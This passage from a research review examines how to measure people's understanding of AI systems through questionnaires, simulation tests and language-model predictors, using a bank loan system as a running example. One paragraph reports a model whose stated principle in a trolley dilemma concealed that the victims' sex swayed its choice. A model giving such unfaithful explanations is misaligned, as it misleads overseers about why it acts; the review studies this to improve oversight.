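Many researchers write a few new statements for each study, so poorly written statements might explain why ratings and simulation scores disagree. Three recent teams took more care. Each started with a large pool of statements, asked experts to judge them, tested them on ordinary readers and used factor analysis on the results. Factor analysis identifies groups of statements whose ratings rise and fall together, so it can show that a set of statements measures something consistently, but not what it measures.

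Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026), in *Perceived System Predictability*, developed a six-statement scale for how predictable an AI system feels, with statements such as "I can tell which responses the system will likely give." They first gave it to 200 people who had seen a made-up system sort colored shapes into two classes. Five versions of the task differed in how consistent the system was and how many examples people saw. These differences accounted for about a quarter of the variance in the ratings, so the scale responds to how predictable a system is, at least with unfamiliar shapes.

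In another study, 200 people saw 20 short restaurant reviews that a simple program had classified as positive or negative, predicted its output for new reviews, and then filled in the questionnaire. Their ratings of how predictable the program felt correlated .050 with how well they predicted it (95 percent confidence interval from about −.09 to .19). These ratings correlated .558 with rated trust and .856 with an existing questionnaire about how transparent, understandable and predictable a system seems.

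The researchers define perceived predictability as a feeling, so for them the low correlation shows that the scale measures something that a prediction test does not. For anyone who hoped to use the questionnaire as a quicker substitute for a prediction test, the low correlation is a clear failure of convergent evidence. Measurement error does not plausibly explain it. The questionnaire's reliability was .874, and even if the prediction test's was as low as .25, the corrected correlation would be only about .11.

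Schuff and colleagues did find a link when they used a statistical model that allowed for curved relationships and accounted for other factors, including trust and the amount of randomness in the program. In that model, people who found the program more predictable were somewhat better at predicting it, while people who trusted it more were worse. Trust could hide the positive relationship until the model accounts for it, because trust goes along with higher perceived predictability but poorer predictions. A bank with only the questionnaire scores would still learn almost nothing about who could predict the system.

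The two measures also responded differently to changes in the program and its display. When the researchers added random noise to the program's word scores, people's predictions got much worse, but they did not report finding the program less predictable. The groups had only 25 people each, so the study could have missed a moderate drop in reported predictability. When the researchers showed the importance of each word as a heatmap instead of a bar chart, people reported finding the program more predictable, but their predictions were no better, which is unsurprising because both displays contained the same information.

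The two other scales have not been compared in this way. In *XEQ Scale for Evaluating XAI Experience Quality*, Wijekoon, Wiratunga and colleagues (2024) wrote 18 statements about the whole experience of getting explanations from a system, including "The experience has improved my understanding of how the AI system works." They asked 238 people to rate good or deliberately poor versions of two systems, one that recommends courses to students and one that handles welfare applications. The good versions averaged 71 points out of 90 and the poor ones 58. Among 35 people who repeated the questionnaire four weeks later, the two sets of scores correlated at .76.

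The researchers call the difference between good and poor versions discriminant validity, but discriminant validity in Campbell and Fiske's sense requires evidence that the scale measures something other than, say, trust or general satisfaction, which this difference does not provide. The researchers did not compare the scale with other questionnaires, because they knew of none that measured the same thing, and they did not test what anyone had understood. The explanations in the poor versions were less varied and fitted users' questions and knowledge less well, so people may have noticed that the explanations were worse without having learned any less.

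In *The Feature Understandability Scale for Human-Centred Explainable AI*, Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2025) ask people about a system's inputs rather than its explanations. They reason that an explanation that mentions an input such as "neoplasm stage" is useless to someone who doesn't know what that is. In their study, 1,440 people each rated three of nine inputs from lending, medicine and hiring. The statements used for the ratings fell into two groups, one about knowing what an input means and how it is measured, and the other about whether it belongs in the prediction. The researchers say the scale measures perceived rather than actual understanding.

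The second group of statements measures approval of an input, which is a problem because overseers sometimes need to understand an input well enough to disapprove of it. The group includes "I think it is fair that the feature influences the outcome." At the bank, an officer who knows what an employment gap is, and knows that it doesn't predict repayment, would disagree and get a lower score than a colleague who had never questioned the rule.

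| Scale | What people rate | Main evidence for the scale | Compared with a test of understanding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived predictability (Schuff and colleagues) | How predictable a system feels | Ratings differ between more and less predictable systems; correlations with trust and a similar scale | Yes: correlation of .050 with correct predictions, and a modest link in a more complex model |
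| Explanation experience (Wijekoon and colleagues) | The quality of an experience with explanations | Ratings differ between good and poor versions; stable over four weeks | No |
| Feature understandability (Rossberg and colleagues) | How well they understand an input | The same two groups of statements appear in a second sample | No |

Readers who see a questionnaire called "validated" should therefore ask what the researchers compared it with. Even experts use the word differently. Wijekoon and colleagues write that the Explanation Satisfaction Scale has passed several validity checks, while Baer and colleagues write that nobody has validated it psychometrically.

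Ratings are still useful in studies of oversight if researchers report them alongside test scores. An officer who knows she can't predict the system will probably check its decisions or ask for help. An officer who feels sure she can predict it, but can't, may let a wrongful rejection through. When Hong and Roth's participants saw explanations, their confidence rose much more than their accuracy, which moved them toward overconfidence, the more dangerous of the two cases.

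### Programs that take the test in place of people

To save the cost of human studies, some researchers give the test to a program instead. Valerie Chen and colleagues proposed an early version, SimEvals, in 2022. They trained a learning algorithm on the information a participant would see, such as an input and its explanation, and measured how often it answered the study's question correctly for new cases. They reported that they could use the algorithm's accuracy to identify the explanations that helped people in three kinds of task, including forward simulation, and recommended the method for screening explanations before a study with people.

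The reasoning behind such a screen is that people can't learn from an explanation what it does not contain. If an algorithm with plenty of training examples can't use the bar charts to predict the loan system's output, a loan officer probably can't learn much from them that she doesn't already know. A high score is weaker evidence that people can use the charts, because the algorithm might rely on a pattern in the third decimal place of the feature weights or need thousands of examples to find one. A volunteer sees 20 charts and looks at the longest bar.

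More recent studies use language models, which need no special training and can read explanations in prose. The leading use is to test the explanations that language models give of their own answers. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* does this with a measure called Normalized Simulatability Gain, or NSG. One language model answers a question and explains its answer, for example whether a patient described in a few lines has heart disease. A second model, the predictor, sees the question and the answer and predicts what the first model will say about a similar patient. It does this once without the explanation and once with it:

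NSG = (*A*with − *A*without)/(1 − *A*without)

*A*with and *A*without are the predictor's accuracies with and without the explanation, and NSG is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers. If accuracy rises from .80 to .86, NSG is .06/.20, or 30 percent. The same six-point rise from .60 gives an NSG of only 15 percent. When accuracy without the explanation is already very high, small changes in accuracy change NSG a lot. For example, a fall from .98 to .97 gives an NSG of −50 percent.

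The researchers tested 18 language models from 2025 on 7,000 pairs of questions from seven datasets about subjects such as health, income and moral dilemmas. The second question in each pair was a real case from the same dataset that differed from the first in at most two details, which avoided the odd machine-made edits used in earlier counterfactual tests. Explanations raised the average accuracy of five predictors by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, an NSG of 11 to 37 percent. The benefit ranged from 6 percent for moral dilemmas to 43 percent for diabetes.

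An explanation could raise a predictor's accuracy without revealing anything about the particular model that wrote it, for instance by giving a sensible account of heart disease. The researchers tested this by replacing each explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. In every family of models, the models' own explanations scored higher on NSG, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. The researchers take this as evidence that models have some special knowledge of themselves. But the replacement explanations still produced about nine-tenths of the gain, so most of the benefit came from information that another model could also supply, perhaps because the models judge such cases in similar ways.

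Some explanations also do harm that averages don't show. In about 5 to 15 percent of cases, depending on the model, all five predictors got the answer wrong after reading the explanation. In one of these, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and steering it into four women. It let the car go straight and explained that it preferred not to take active measures. When the men and women changed places, it swerved. An overseer who relied on the stated principle would have predicted that it would go straight again, and would have missed that the victims' sex affected the decision.

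Some wrong predictions are unavoidable because a language model may answer the same question differently at different times. For two of the models, the researchers asked each question many times and calculated that a perfect predictor could reach an NSG of at most 78 percent for one and 91 percent for the other. The actual NSG was about 35 percent for both, so randomness accounts for less than half of the shortfall.

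### People and language models on the same task

All five predictors in that study were language models, so the study did not directly measure what people would learn from the explanations. Hong and Roth gave their test with follow-up questions to both people and language models. Explanations raised a stronger language model's accuracy by about 15 percentage points on average and a weaker one's by about 31, but the 28 human participants gained only two points.

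That is an NSG of about 5 percent. The figure is uncertain, since two points amount to about 15 more right answers out of 700. The comparison is also imperfect, because the averages for the language models cover explanations from three models, while people saw only GPT-4's. But the difference is so large that a researcher who had tested only language models would have greatly overestimated how much these explanations help people.

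A language model made the same yes-or-no prediction as a person on 60.1 percent of questions without explanations and 59.1 percent with them. This is not much agreement, since the two would agree on about 55 percent if the model were right on 70 percent of the questions and its mistakes were unrelated to people's.

Explanations also helped people and language models on different questions. People gained most, six points, when the follow-up question added background facts. The stronger language model gained little on those questions because it already did well on them without an explanation. It gained more on questions that changed a word such as "all" to "some", where people gained two points. With so few participants, the order of the human results could easily change. Still, the study does not support the idea that the same explanations help both language models and people.

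The participants' comments suggest one reason. Explanations helped when they stated a principle that applied directly to the follow-up question, but a detail that sounded relevant sometimes misled people. One explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs. A participant took this to mean that the robot would call police work dangerous, and changed a correct prediction to a wrong one. Researchers who want to substitute a language model for human participants would need to show that the same details mislead it.

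### When language models bypass the explanation

A language model may also answer without using the explanation much. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* describes tests in which language models predicted how a text classifier would label new texts. The classifier's labels had ordinary names, such as "surgeon" and "dentist", so the language models could label the texts themselves. Most of their predictions were the same with or without explanations. On one set of film reviews, they gave the true label almost every time, even though the researchers had chosen the reviews so that the classifier was often wrong.

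One comparison shows how little an explanation's content could matter. The researchers used two methods to describe what the classifier associated with dentists. One produced the words "D.D.S., Dentistry, teeth, board-certified", which are plainly relevant. The other listed academic words such as "Professor" and "Faculty" as evidence that someone was not a dentist. Language models given either method's explanations had the same average score, .712, on the texts about dentists, physicians and surgeons.

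Instructing the language models to imitate the classifier generally lowered their scores. Explanations made more difference when the texts were hard to label, as with a set of online comments that expressed similar emotions such as anger and annoyance. The researchers do not claim that the language models ignored the explanations altogether, because small gains could also mean that the explanations contained little useful information, and this kind of test can't distinguish between the two possibilities.

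Unlike leakage, bypassing pushes NSG toward zero, because a predictor that relies on its own opinion will give the same answer with and without the explanation. Gains of 11 to 37 percent therefore show that the predictors responded to the explanations. Low gains are harder to interpret. The low figure for moral dilemmas could come from poor explanations, predictors with firm views of their own, or both.

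Using several language models is a weaker safeguard than it appears. Of the four the researchers tried, three made the same prediction about 85 percent of the time and led to similar conclusions, while the fourth reversed the pattern. Agreement among the three is convergent evidence only if they reached their answers in different ways. If they all labeled the texts themselves, they would agree because they share a method, as two questionnaires do.

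### When automated scores can stand in for human ones

Whether an evaluation needs human subjects depends on what the researcher wants to claim. If a program predicts an AI system better when given an explanation, that is direct evidence that the explanation contains information about the system. The researcher should also test the program without explanations and with explanations from the wrong cases, which should not help. If a language model will monitor the loan system, the relevant score is that model's own. But if the claim is that an explanation helps loan officers, automated scores can replace human ones only after a study has shown that the two agree.

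The language model doesn't have to agree with people on every answer to help researchers choose an explanation method. It could be far more accurate than people, as long as the methods that help it more also help people more. To check this, researchers would have to test several methods on both. If the two sets of scores were unrelated, three methods would still come out in the same order one time in six, but five would do so only one time in 120. Hong and Roth's study can't show whether the orders match, because it tested people on only two kinds of written explanation from a single model.

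Such a result would apply to methods and tasks like the ones in the study. A language model that ranked five kinds of bar chart as people do might still rank written explanations differently, since it can read a page of close reasoning in seconds, while a tired officer may read only the first line. A newer version of the model might also not be a good substitute for people. Hong and Roth's stronger model gained half as much from explanations as the weaker one, so the choice of language model can change an explanation's apparent value more than many changes to the explanation would.

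Automated scores can't help a bank choose its overseers, because even a language model that matched the average volunteer exactly wouldn't show which officers had worked out the gap rule.

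## Familiar tasks and prior knowledge

A loan officer with ten years of experience and a volunteer who has never seen a loan application may get the same simulation score for different reasons. Both have prior knowledge that did not come from the explanations. Whether that knowledge distorts the score or is part of what it should measure depends on what the knowledge is about and what the bank wants to learn from the score.

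### Three kinds of familiarity

A participant may be familiar with the subject matter (who tends to repay loans), with the AI system (how it decided earlier applications), or with the format of the explanation and the test (what a purple bar means). Each kind of familiarity can raise or lower a simulation score.

| Familiar with | How it can raise the score | How it can lower the score |
|---|---|---|
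| Subject matter | The officer expects sound decisions, and the system usually makes them | She expects the system to approve Ana, because she knows that people with employment gaps repay |
| AI system | She has seen it reject other people with gaps | The bank has updated the system, and she predicts what the old version would do |
| Format | She can compare the bars at a glance | She is used to charts in which purple means approval |

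Only familiarity with the AI system counts as knowledge of the system itself. Even this familiarity can spoil a comparison of two explanation methods, because officers who already know the gap rule can't learn it from either method.

Unfamiliar formats are a common obstacle. Bin Rawshan and colleagues kept 340 participants for their main study and excluded another 300 who failed questions about how to read the screen and the explanations. In *CoAX*, the same researchers kept 335 and excluded 165. This screening keeps misreadings out of the scores, but the results describe only people who could read the explanation after a short tutorial, and a bank using these explanations would have to train everyone else.

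The three kinds of familiarity correspond to three mental models, of lending, the AI system and the explanation. *Explaining black-box classifiers using post-hoc explanations-by-example* (Kenny, Ford and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment that suggests why researchers should distinguish between them. People judged an AI's readings of handwritten digits, with error rates from 3 to 60 percent. Some participants also saw similar digits from the AI's training data. They still recognized the AI's mistakes, but rated them as less wrong than other participants did. Plausibly, the examples left people's knowledge of digits unchanged but altered their view of the AI by making its mistakes look understandable.

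### What recognition contributes in image studies

All of those participants could read the digits. In *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts*, Ford and Keane (2022) gave a similar task to 96 native English speakers, using ordinary digits and digits in Kannada, an Indian script. Participants first saw a typical image of each digit, then judged whether the AI had classified each item correctly. Each classification came with three similar examples as an explanation.

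Participants recognized almost all of the AI's correct answers on ordinary digits and 90 percent on Kannada digits. They identified 77 percent of its errors on ordinary digits but only 43 percent on Kannada digits. They spent about 15 seconds on an error in either script, so they did not miss the Kannada errors by rushing. The study had no group without explanations, so it can't show whether the examples helped, but it does show that the examples did not make up for not knowing the script. Checking the AI's answers is also closer to an officer's work than predicting them.

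When people predict an AI's output instead of judging it, recognizing what an item shows can mislead them. Colin and colleagues expected their participants to be able to tell huskies from wolves, so they balanced the items between those the classifier got right and those it got wrong. They didn't do this for a set of leaves from two plant families, because they didn't expect online volunteers to know botany.

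Yet people without explanations did better on the leaves than on the huskies and wolves. They correctly predicted 70.1 percent of the classifier's outputs for leaves after five examples and 78.6 percent after 15, compared with 55.7 and 62.9 percent for huskies and wolves. Participants may have quickly learned to tell the leaves apart by eye, which would be enough to predict a classifier that was usually right. Three of the six kinds of heatmap still clearly improved predictions, but choosing an unfamiliar subject did not prevent ordinary visual skill from affecting the scores.

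Heatmaps also rely on that skill. They mark the areas of an image that influenced the classifier, and viewers must work out for themselves what in those areas mattered. This is easy if the marked area is snow but hard if it is the ears of two species of fox, as it might have been in the set of failures where no method helped. Colin and colleagues found that heatmaps were less useful when the marked areas of the two classes looked alike. They had only three sets of images, which differed in many other ways, so the evidence is only suggestive. If they are right, a zoologist might learn more than a volunteer from the same heatmap.

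### What an explanation can teach

A formal argument by Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, leads to a stronger conclusion: without knowledge of the subject, a person can't use an ordinary explanation to find an AI's errors. They distinguish three things a person might understand about an input *x*:

- *f*(*x*), the right answer;
- *g*(*x*), the AI's output;
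- *z*(*x*), which is 1 if the two differ and 0 if they match.

For Ana, *f*(*x*) is approval, *g*(*x*) is rejection, and *z*(*x*) is 1. Most explanation methods, including LIME, work only from *g*. Such an explanation carries information about *g*, so it can help a person predict the output when it is hidden. An overseer already sees the output and needs to know whether it is right, and the explanation adds no information about that. Given Ana's application and the bank's system, the bar chart would look the same whether or not she was going to repay.

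The missing information has to come from the person. Chen and colleagues imagine an alien who knows no human language and is sorting articles by topic with an AI's help. If the explanation highlights "basketball", the alien can learn that the AI connects this string of symbols with the sports category, but not whether the connection makes sense.

Similarly, bar charts could teach the gap rule to both a volunteer and an officer, but only the officer could use it to find wrongful rejections. A gain in volunteers' simulation scores therefore doesn't show whether, or how much, the explanation would help officers.

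The proof covers one case at a time and assumes that the explanation draws only on the AI. It would not apply to a chart that also reported how often the system had been wrong about people with gaps, which is the kind of information Chen and colleagues recommend adding. The proof also doesn't guarantee that prior knowledge will help, because an officer who wrongly believed that gaps predict default would find the chart reassuring.

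In an accompanying experiment, 242 people guessed whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. They saw the person's age and education, a prediction attributed to an AI, and which of the two features had supposedly influenced it more. For 106 participants, the researchers renamed the features "A" and "B". These participants agreed with the predictions 70.6 percent of the time, compared with 54.3 percent for those who saw the real names. The researchers had invented the predictions and made half of them contradict common sense, so people who knew what the features meant had reason to disagree with about half of them.

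The explanations made less difference. Among people who believed that income rises with both education and age, and that education matters more, agreement was 90.7 percent when a sensible prediction came with a sensible explanation. It was 83.6 percent when the same prediction came with an explanation that contradicted their beliefs. When the prediction itself contradicted their beliefs, agreement fell to 25 percent or less. These participants relied mainly on what they already thought about income and used the explanation to make small adjustments.

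### How people arrive at their predictions

Rong and colleagues found that user studies of explanations rarely draw on cognitive science. Two studies from 2026 do, by examining what people think as they predict an AI's output. *CoAX* had 20 students think aloud while predicting an AI's decisions on matters such as the quality of a wine. In *Rules or Weights?*, the same researchers had 24 students do this with different explanations. For each study, the researchers wrote computer models of the strategies they had heard and fitted them to the answers of hundreds of online participants.

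The table lists the main strategies for forward simulation and whether each one requires a model of the AI.

| Strategy | What the participant does | Requires a model of the AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Adding up visible bars | Compares the bars for each output | No |
| Adding up from memory | Recalls which way each input pushes, and how strongly | Yes, a rough one |
| Matching on a few inputs | Picks inputs that seem to matter and recalls cases with similar values | Partly, since the choice may come from beliefs about the subject |
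| Matching on highlighted inputs | Recalls cases that resemble this one on the inputs the explanation ranks highest | Partly, since the explanation chooses the inputs |
| Matching importance scores | Looks for patterns in the explanation and ignores the input's values | No, only a model of the explanation |
| Following a visible decision tree | Answers each question in the tree until it gives an output | No |
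| Following a remembered tree | Recalls the questions and their cutoffs | Yes |

When participants in *CoAX* could see bars for and against each output, adding up the bars was the best-fitting strategy for everyone except those whose answers looked random. Without the bars, only 32 to 65 percent, depending on the dataset, still seemed to add up inputs from memory. The rest switched to matching a few inputs, as did people who had never seen an explanation. A high score with the bars on screen is therefore weak evidence that someone has a mental model of the AI.

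Some people did learn about the AI from the explanations. When tested without explanations, participants who had practiced with explanations generally outscored those who had not. In *Rules or Weights?*, what people retained depended on the format. Participants correctly predicted 78.7 percent of outputs for mushrooms and 74.8 percent for wine with a decision tree on screen, but only 63.9 percent for each without it. Participants who had learned a numerical weight for each input did about as well with the weights hidden as with them visible.

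Prior beliefs influenced participants' answers in these tasks even though the researchers had tried to prevent it. *CoAX* replaced the output names with "Label 1" and "Label 2" but kept input names such as "Vinegar Taint". One participant assumed that vinegar taint affects a wine's quality and ignored most of the other inputs. That participant would have scored well if the AI's predictions also happened to depend on vinegar taint.

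*CoAX* inferred each person's strategy from only 18 answers at a time by choosing the one that fit best, but different strategies often lead to the same answer. Random guessing was the best fit for about 14 percent of participants. Researchers could distinguish the strategies more reliably by including items on which the strategies lead to different answers.

### When subject knowledge belongs in the score

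Researchers can remove prior beliefs by using abstract materials, as Baer and colleagues did with their curves. But real overseers have prior knowledge, and Chen and colleagues argue that they need it to find errors. A test that excludes this knowledge can show whether an explanation conveys what an AI does, but not whether an overseer could use that information. If participants can draw on prior knowledge, however, they may score well because they know the subject, even when they know nothing about the AI.

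Whether lending knowledge belongs in the construct depends on which claim the score should support. It is irrelevant if the claim is that someone knows how the loan system behaves. But if the claim is that a loan officer understands enough to judge and correct the system's decisions, a test that leaves out lending knowledge underrepresents the construct.

The same knowledge can lower an officer's simulation score but help her overturn Ana's rejection, so a bank that chose its overseers by that score might turn away good ones.

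Some evidence suggests that subject knowledge helps people resist bad advice from an AI. Ford and Keane describe an experiment by Murat Dikmen and Catherine Burns in which non-experts made investments with an AI assistant that was sometimes wrong. Participants who learned why particular factors matter made fewer risky investments, sometimes against the assistant's advice. Researchers who can't recruit loan officers could borrow this design and teach half their volunteers which applicants repay. They could then test whether an explanation helps only the volunteers who know enough to use it.

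### Telling the two kinds of knowledge apart

Researchers could separate knowledge of lending from knowledge of the AI with a simple method that asks about both. After participants have predicted the system's decisions, researchers could show them the same applications again and ask what the bank ought to decide. Someone who answers "reject" and then "approve" for Ana knows the rule and knows that it is wrong. Two answers of "approve" suggest that the participant knows lending but not the system. Two answers of "reject" could come from someone who has learned the rule and agrees with it, or from someone who dislikes employment gaps and knows nothing about the system.

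Applications on which the AI and common sense disagree are especially informative, because knowledge of lending alone leads to the wrong prediction. Researchers should identify them by asking people who have the same background as the participants, but have never seen the system, to predict its decisions. Ana's application is such a case for officers who know that people with gaps repay, but not for volunteers who think the gap rule is prudent.

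The groups with and without explanations should also have the same background, since officers and volunteers start from different levels. Colin and colleagues added another control group, who saw heatmaps of whatever naturally catches the eye in a picture, made without the classifier. On huskies and wolves, this group ended up at 61.4 percent, slightly below people with no heatmaps, so the gains from real heatmaps did not come just from having something extra to look at.

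Researchers should measure expertise instead of assuming it. Chen and colleagues expected most people to think that income rises with both education and age and that education matters more, but only 70 of the 136 participants they asked held both beliefs. For the loan system, a short test on past loans with known outcomes would show who can tell good risks from bad ones. Researchers could then report an explanation's effect separately for participants with higher and lower scores.

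Psychometricians also look for differential item functioning, where people from two groups are equally good at what a test measures but have different chances of getting an item right. A common check, the Mantel–Haenszel method, compares people from the two groups who have similar total scores. In the invented results below, volunteers and officers predict the decision on Ana's application as part of a 20-item test.

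| Total score | Volunteers who predicted correctly | Officers who predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 10 to 14 | 30 of 50 | 15 of 50 |
| 15 to 19 | 40 of 50 | 25 of 50 |

The method combines the score bands into a single odds ratio:

*α* = Σ(*v*₁*o*₀/*n*) / Σ(*v*₀*o*₁/*n*)

In each band, *v*₁ and *v*₀ are the numbers of volunteers who were right and wrong, *o*₁ and *o*₀ are the corresponding numbers of officers, and *n* is the total number of people. An *α* of 1 would mean no difference between the groups. In this example, *α* is (10.5 + 10)/(3 + 2.5), or about 3.7, so the volunteers' odds of predicting Ana's rejection are about 3.7 times those of officers with similar totals.

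The ratio doesn't explain the difference. If interviews showed that the officers misread the application because their own bank records gaps differently, researchers should rewrite the item. If the officers expected approval because they know that people with gaps repay, their wrong answer correctly shows that they don't know the gap rule. Researchers should then keep the item, but the bank shouldn't treat the wrong answer as a sign of poor judgment about loans.

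The check requires far more officers than most banks could spare, and it can miss an advantage that is present throughout the test. If lending knowledge helps officers on every ordinary application, it also raises their total scores, and the check will match them with volunteers who know more about the system. To detect that advantage, researchers would have to give the test to officers and volunteers who had never seen any of the system's decisions.

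## Learning within and across sessions

A volunteer who scores .60 on the loan test in one session and .75 in a later one may have learned how the loan system works, but he may also have become used to the test, remembered its questions or tried harder. Overseers work with the same AI system for months, so researchers need to know which gains come from knowledge of the system and whether those gains last.

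### Why scores rise

| What changed | What the volunteer does differently | How researchers can check |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the AI | He expects the system to reject people with long employment gaps | Test him on new applications, and on another bank's system, where this knowledge shouldn't help |
| Familiarity with the format | He no longer confuses his own opinion with the system's decision | Give him the same kind of test about an AI he has never seen |
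| Memory for items | He recognizes Ana's application and recalls the answer | Use new applications |
| Effort | He concentrates because there is a bonus, or rushes because he is bored | Keep incentives the same and compare response times |

Practice effects are improvements that come from having taken a test before. Their size depends partly on feedback. A volunteer who was told the system's decision on a case can recall it if the same case appears a week later. Without feedback, he can recall only his own guess, and repeating it would hide anything he has learned since.

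Scores can improve by several points with practice, even without explanations. In Colin and colleagues' study of image classifiers, people who never saw a heatmap improved by about seven points on huskies and wolves between their first and third tests. According to *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), which describes the same experiments, each test used seven new images, so these people were not recalling answers. They could have been learning about the classifier, the test, or huskies and wolves. The further gains from real heatmaps were probably not due to effort alone, since heatmaps unrelated to the classifier gave no benefit.

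### Performance during practice and lasting learning

In the review *Learning versus performance*, the psychologists Nicholas Soderstrom and Robert Bjork use "performance" for what people can do during practice or just after it, and "learning" for relatively permanent changes that support later recall and use. Either can change without the other. A student who rereads a chapter five times in one evening may do well on a test that night and badly on one a month later. Spreading the readings over several weeks feels less productive but usually leads to better recall.

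*Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* (2022) measured both immediate benefit and learning, and found that the best kind of AI help depended on which was measured. Participants who saw an AI's explanation, but not its recommendation, before making a nutrition decision averaged .422 for immediate benefit, compared with .144 for those who got an explanation as feedback after deciding. For learning, the two groups were about equal (.342 and .320), and both scored well above people who got minimal feedback (.138). A replication supported all of these conclusions. Measuring only immediate benefit would have missed the value of explanations given as feedback.

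A simulation test taken minutes after studying explanations mostly measures performance rather than learning. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) reports a similar case, in which people who had used an AI assistant kept some of their advantage in an exercise without it. Because the exercise came immediately afterward, the paper says the gains "carry over" and avoids calling this learning.

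### The missing comparison group

Hase and Bansal had people predict the same outputs before and after restudying the examples with explanations, and wrote that any improvement was "attributable only to the addition of explanations". But the second look at the examples could have helped too, especially as participants knew from the first test what to look for. Reusing the questions did rule out a difference in question difficulty between the two tests.

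Hase and Bansal did consider regression to the mean as another cause of improvement. People who score unusually low are partly unlucky, so they tend to score higher next time. If a test's reliability is .50, someone who scores .60 when the average is .70 can expect about .65 on an equivalent second test without having learned anything. The largest gains in their study came from groups that started above the average or, in one case, just over a point below it, so regression to the mean is unlikely to explain those gains. This doesn't rule out practice, which can raise a group's score wherever it started.

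The way to measure practice is to have some people restudy the examples without explanations. Suppose 200 volunteers take the loan test, study the same past decisions again and retake the test. A random half see bar charts while restudying and gain 11 points. The other half see only the decisions and gain 6. The effect of the explanations is the difference between the two gains:

(after − before, with explanations) − (after − before, without) = 11 − 6 = 5 points

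Without the second group, the estimated effect of the bar charts would have been more than twice their real effect. A third group that retook the test without restudying the decisions could show how many of the 6 points came from repeating the test. If that group gained 2 points, the other 4 came from seeing the decisions again.

This comparison requires many more people. If individual gains have a standard deviation of 15 points, the 95 percent confidence interval for the 11-point gain runs from about 8 to 14, while the interval for the 5-point difference runs from about 1 to 9. Making the second interval as narrow as the first would take 200 people in each group. That is 400 in total, four times the 100 who saw the bar charts.

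In Hase and Bansal's forward test, scores fell slightly with three of the five kinds of explanation. Practice may have helped very little, or tiredness and confusing explanations may have cancelled its benefit. A group that restudied without explanations would have helped distinguish these possibilities.

Hong and Roth also had people predict without explanations first and with them afterward, so experience with the task could account for some of the two-point gain. They asked participants to write down how they made each guess, and doing so may itself have taught the participants something. In *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019) had warned that experimental procedures can implicitly require participants to explain things to themselves, and recommended that researchers describe their control conditions more fully.

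Some later studies have a better basis for comparison. In *Conversational Explanations* (2025), people repeated measures of understanding after either a conversation about an explanation or a reading session, so the gain from reading can serve as a baseline. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) compared groups' scores after the intervention, adjusting statistically for their scores before it. This often works better than subtracting the earlier score from the later one, because it does not rely on a person who was 10 points ahead by luck staying 10 points ahead.

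### Remembering an explanation

An explanation can be accurate but too complicated to remember. Bo, Hao and Lim (2024), in *Incremental XAI*, tried to solve this problem by teaching a simple rule first and then the exceptions. Their AI predicted house prices from the number of bathrooms, the living area, a quality grade and the age of the house. The explanations gave a dollar amount for each input, such as $17,000 per bathroom, and people could multiply and add to estimate the AI's prediction. The researchers compared four versions:

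- **Global:** one set of amounts for all houses.
- **Subglobal:** one set for houses under 2,500 square feet and a separate set for larger ones.
- **Incremental:** one set for the smaller houses, plus the changes needed for larger ones. An extra thousand square feet added $95,000 to the price of a smaller house, for example, and $120,000 more than that to a larger one.
- **Local:** a different set for each house, produced by LIME.

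The simpler versions matched the AI's predictions less closely. On average, the global version's estimates differed from those predictions by $68,400, the incremental version's by $53,800, the subglobal version's by $48,500 and the local version's by $32,400.

In the main experiment, 160 people each worked through 30 houses with one version. For each house, they first predicted the AI's price without an explanation, then again with the explanation on screen, and finally saw the AI's actual prediction. At the end, they tried to recall the dollar amounts. The researchers call prediction without the explanation "sustained understanding" and prediction with it "supported understanding".

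| Version of the explanation | Average error with explanation on screen | Average error without it |
|---|---|---|
| Global | $145,100 | $270,100 |
| Subglobal, incremental and local combined | $66,000 | $172,600 |

The global version was clearly the worst on both measures. But even with the better versions, participants' errors were more than two and a half times as large without the explanation as with it. An error of $172,600 is 29 percent of the average house price, $589,800. With the explanation on screen, participants could copy its estimate of the AI's price, so those predictions are weak evidence of what they knew.

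People given the local version did as well overall as those given the subglobal or incremental version, but their errors were about $105,000 larger when they predicted the prices of large houses without the explanation. Bo and colleagues conclude that people did not retain what they understood from local explanations, which is too strong given the overall result. People who had learned the incremental or global version were slightly faster at predicting a price without help, taking 46.8 seconds compared with 55.7 seconds for the others.

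The recall results were less impressive, as participants remembered most amounts about equally well whichever version they had seen. The main exception was the starting amount, to which all the others are added. People with the incremental version recalled it more accurately than those with the global or local version, but not significantly more so than those with the subglobal version.

Every participant saw some explanation and then the AI's actual prices, so the study can't show how much people would have learned from the prices alone. It also shows little about lasting memory, because the median participant finished in 96 minutes and the recall test came straight after the last house. The researchers call the learning time "brief" and suggest that with more time people might also learn the subglobal version better.

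### Wrong explanations and later work

If people remember explanations, they may also remember wrong ones. Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Be Fooled*, tested this by asking 160 people to identify buildings as Art Nouveau, Art Deco or Georgian. Participants classified six images alone, then 12 with one of four levels of help, and then six more alone. The AI's answers were always right, but some of its explanations were wrong. These described features visible in the picture but gave reasons that belonged to another style. Afterward, participants described each style in their own words, and a language model graded the descriptions.

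| Help with the 12 images | Correct with help | Correct alone afterward | Change from first test, in points | Grade for descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8% | 51.3% | −2.9 | 57.2% |
| AI's answer | 87.9% | 65.4% | +13.8 | 62.4% |
| AI's answer and correct explanation | 92.5% | 72.5% | +13.7 | 60.0% |
| AI's answer and wrong explanation | 86.0% | 63.3% | +11.2 | 54.6% |

The paper's abstract says that wrong explanations impaired people's ability to do the task afterward, but the evidence for this is weak. People who had seen wrong explanations scored 9.2 points lower on the last test than those who had seen correct ones, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = .085). The changes from the first test imply that the group with correct explanations was already about seven points ahead before anyone had received help, and the two groups' improvements differed by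 only 2.5 points. People who had seen wrong explanations also scored 12 points higher on the last test than people who had received no help.

Spitzer and colleagues also point out that scores fell more in the groups that lost access to the AI than in the group that never had it. This larger drop does not mean that the AI groups learned less, because copying correct answers had raised their scores while they had the AI, and all three groups still finished ahead of the group without it.

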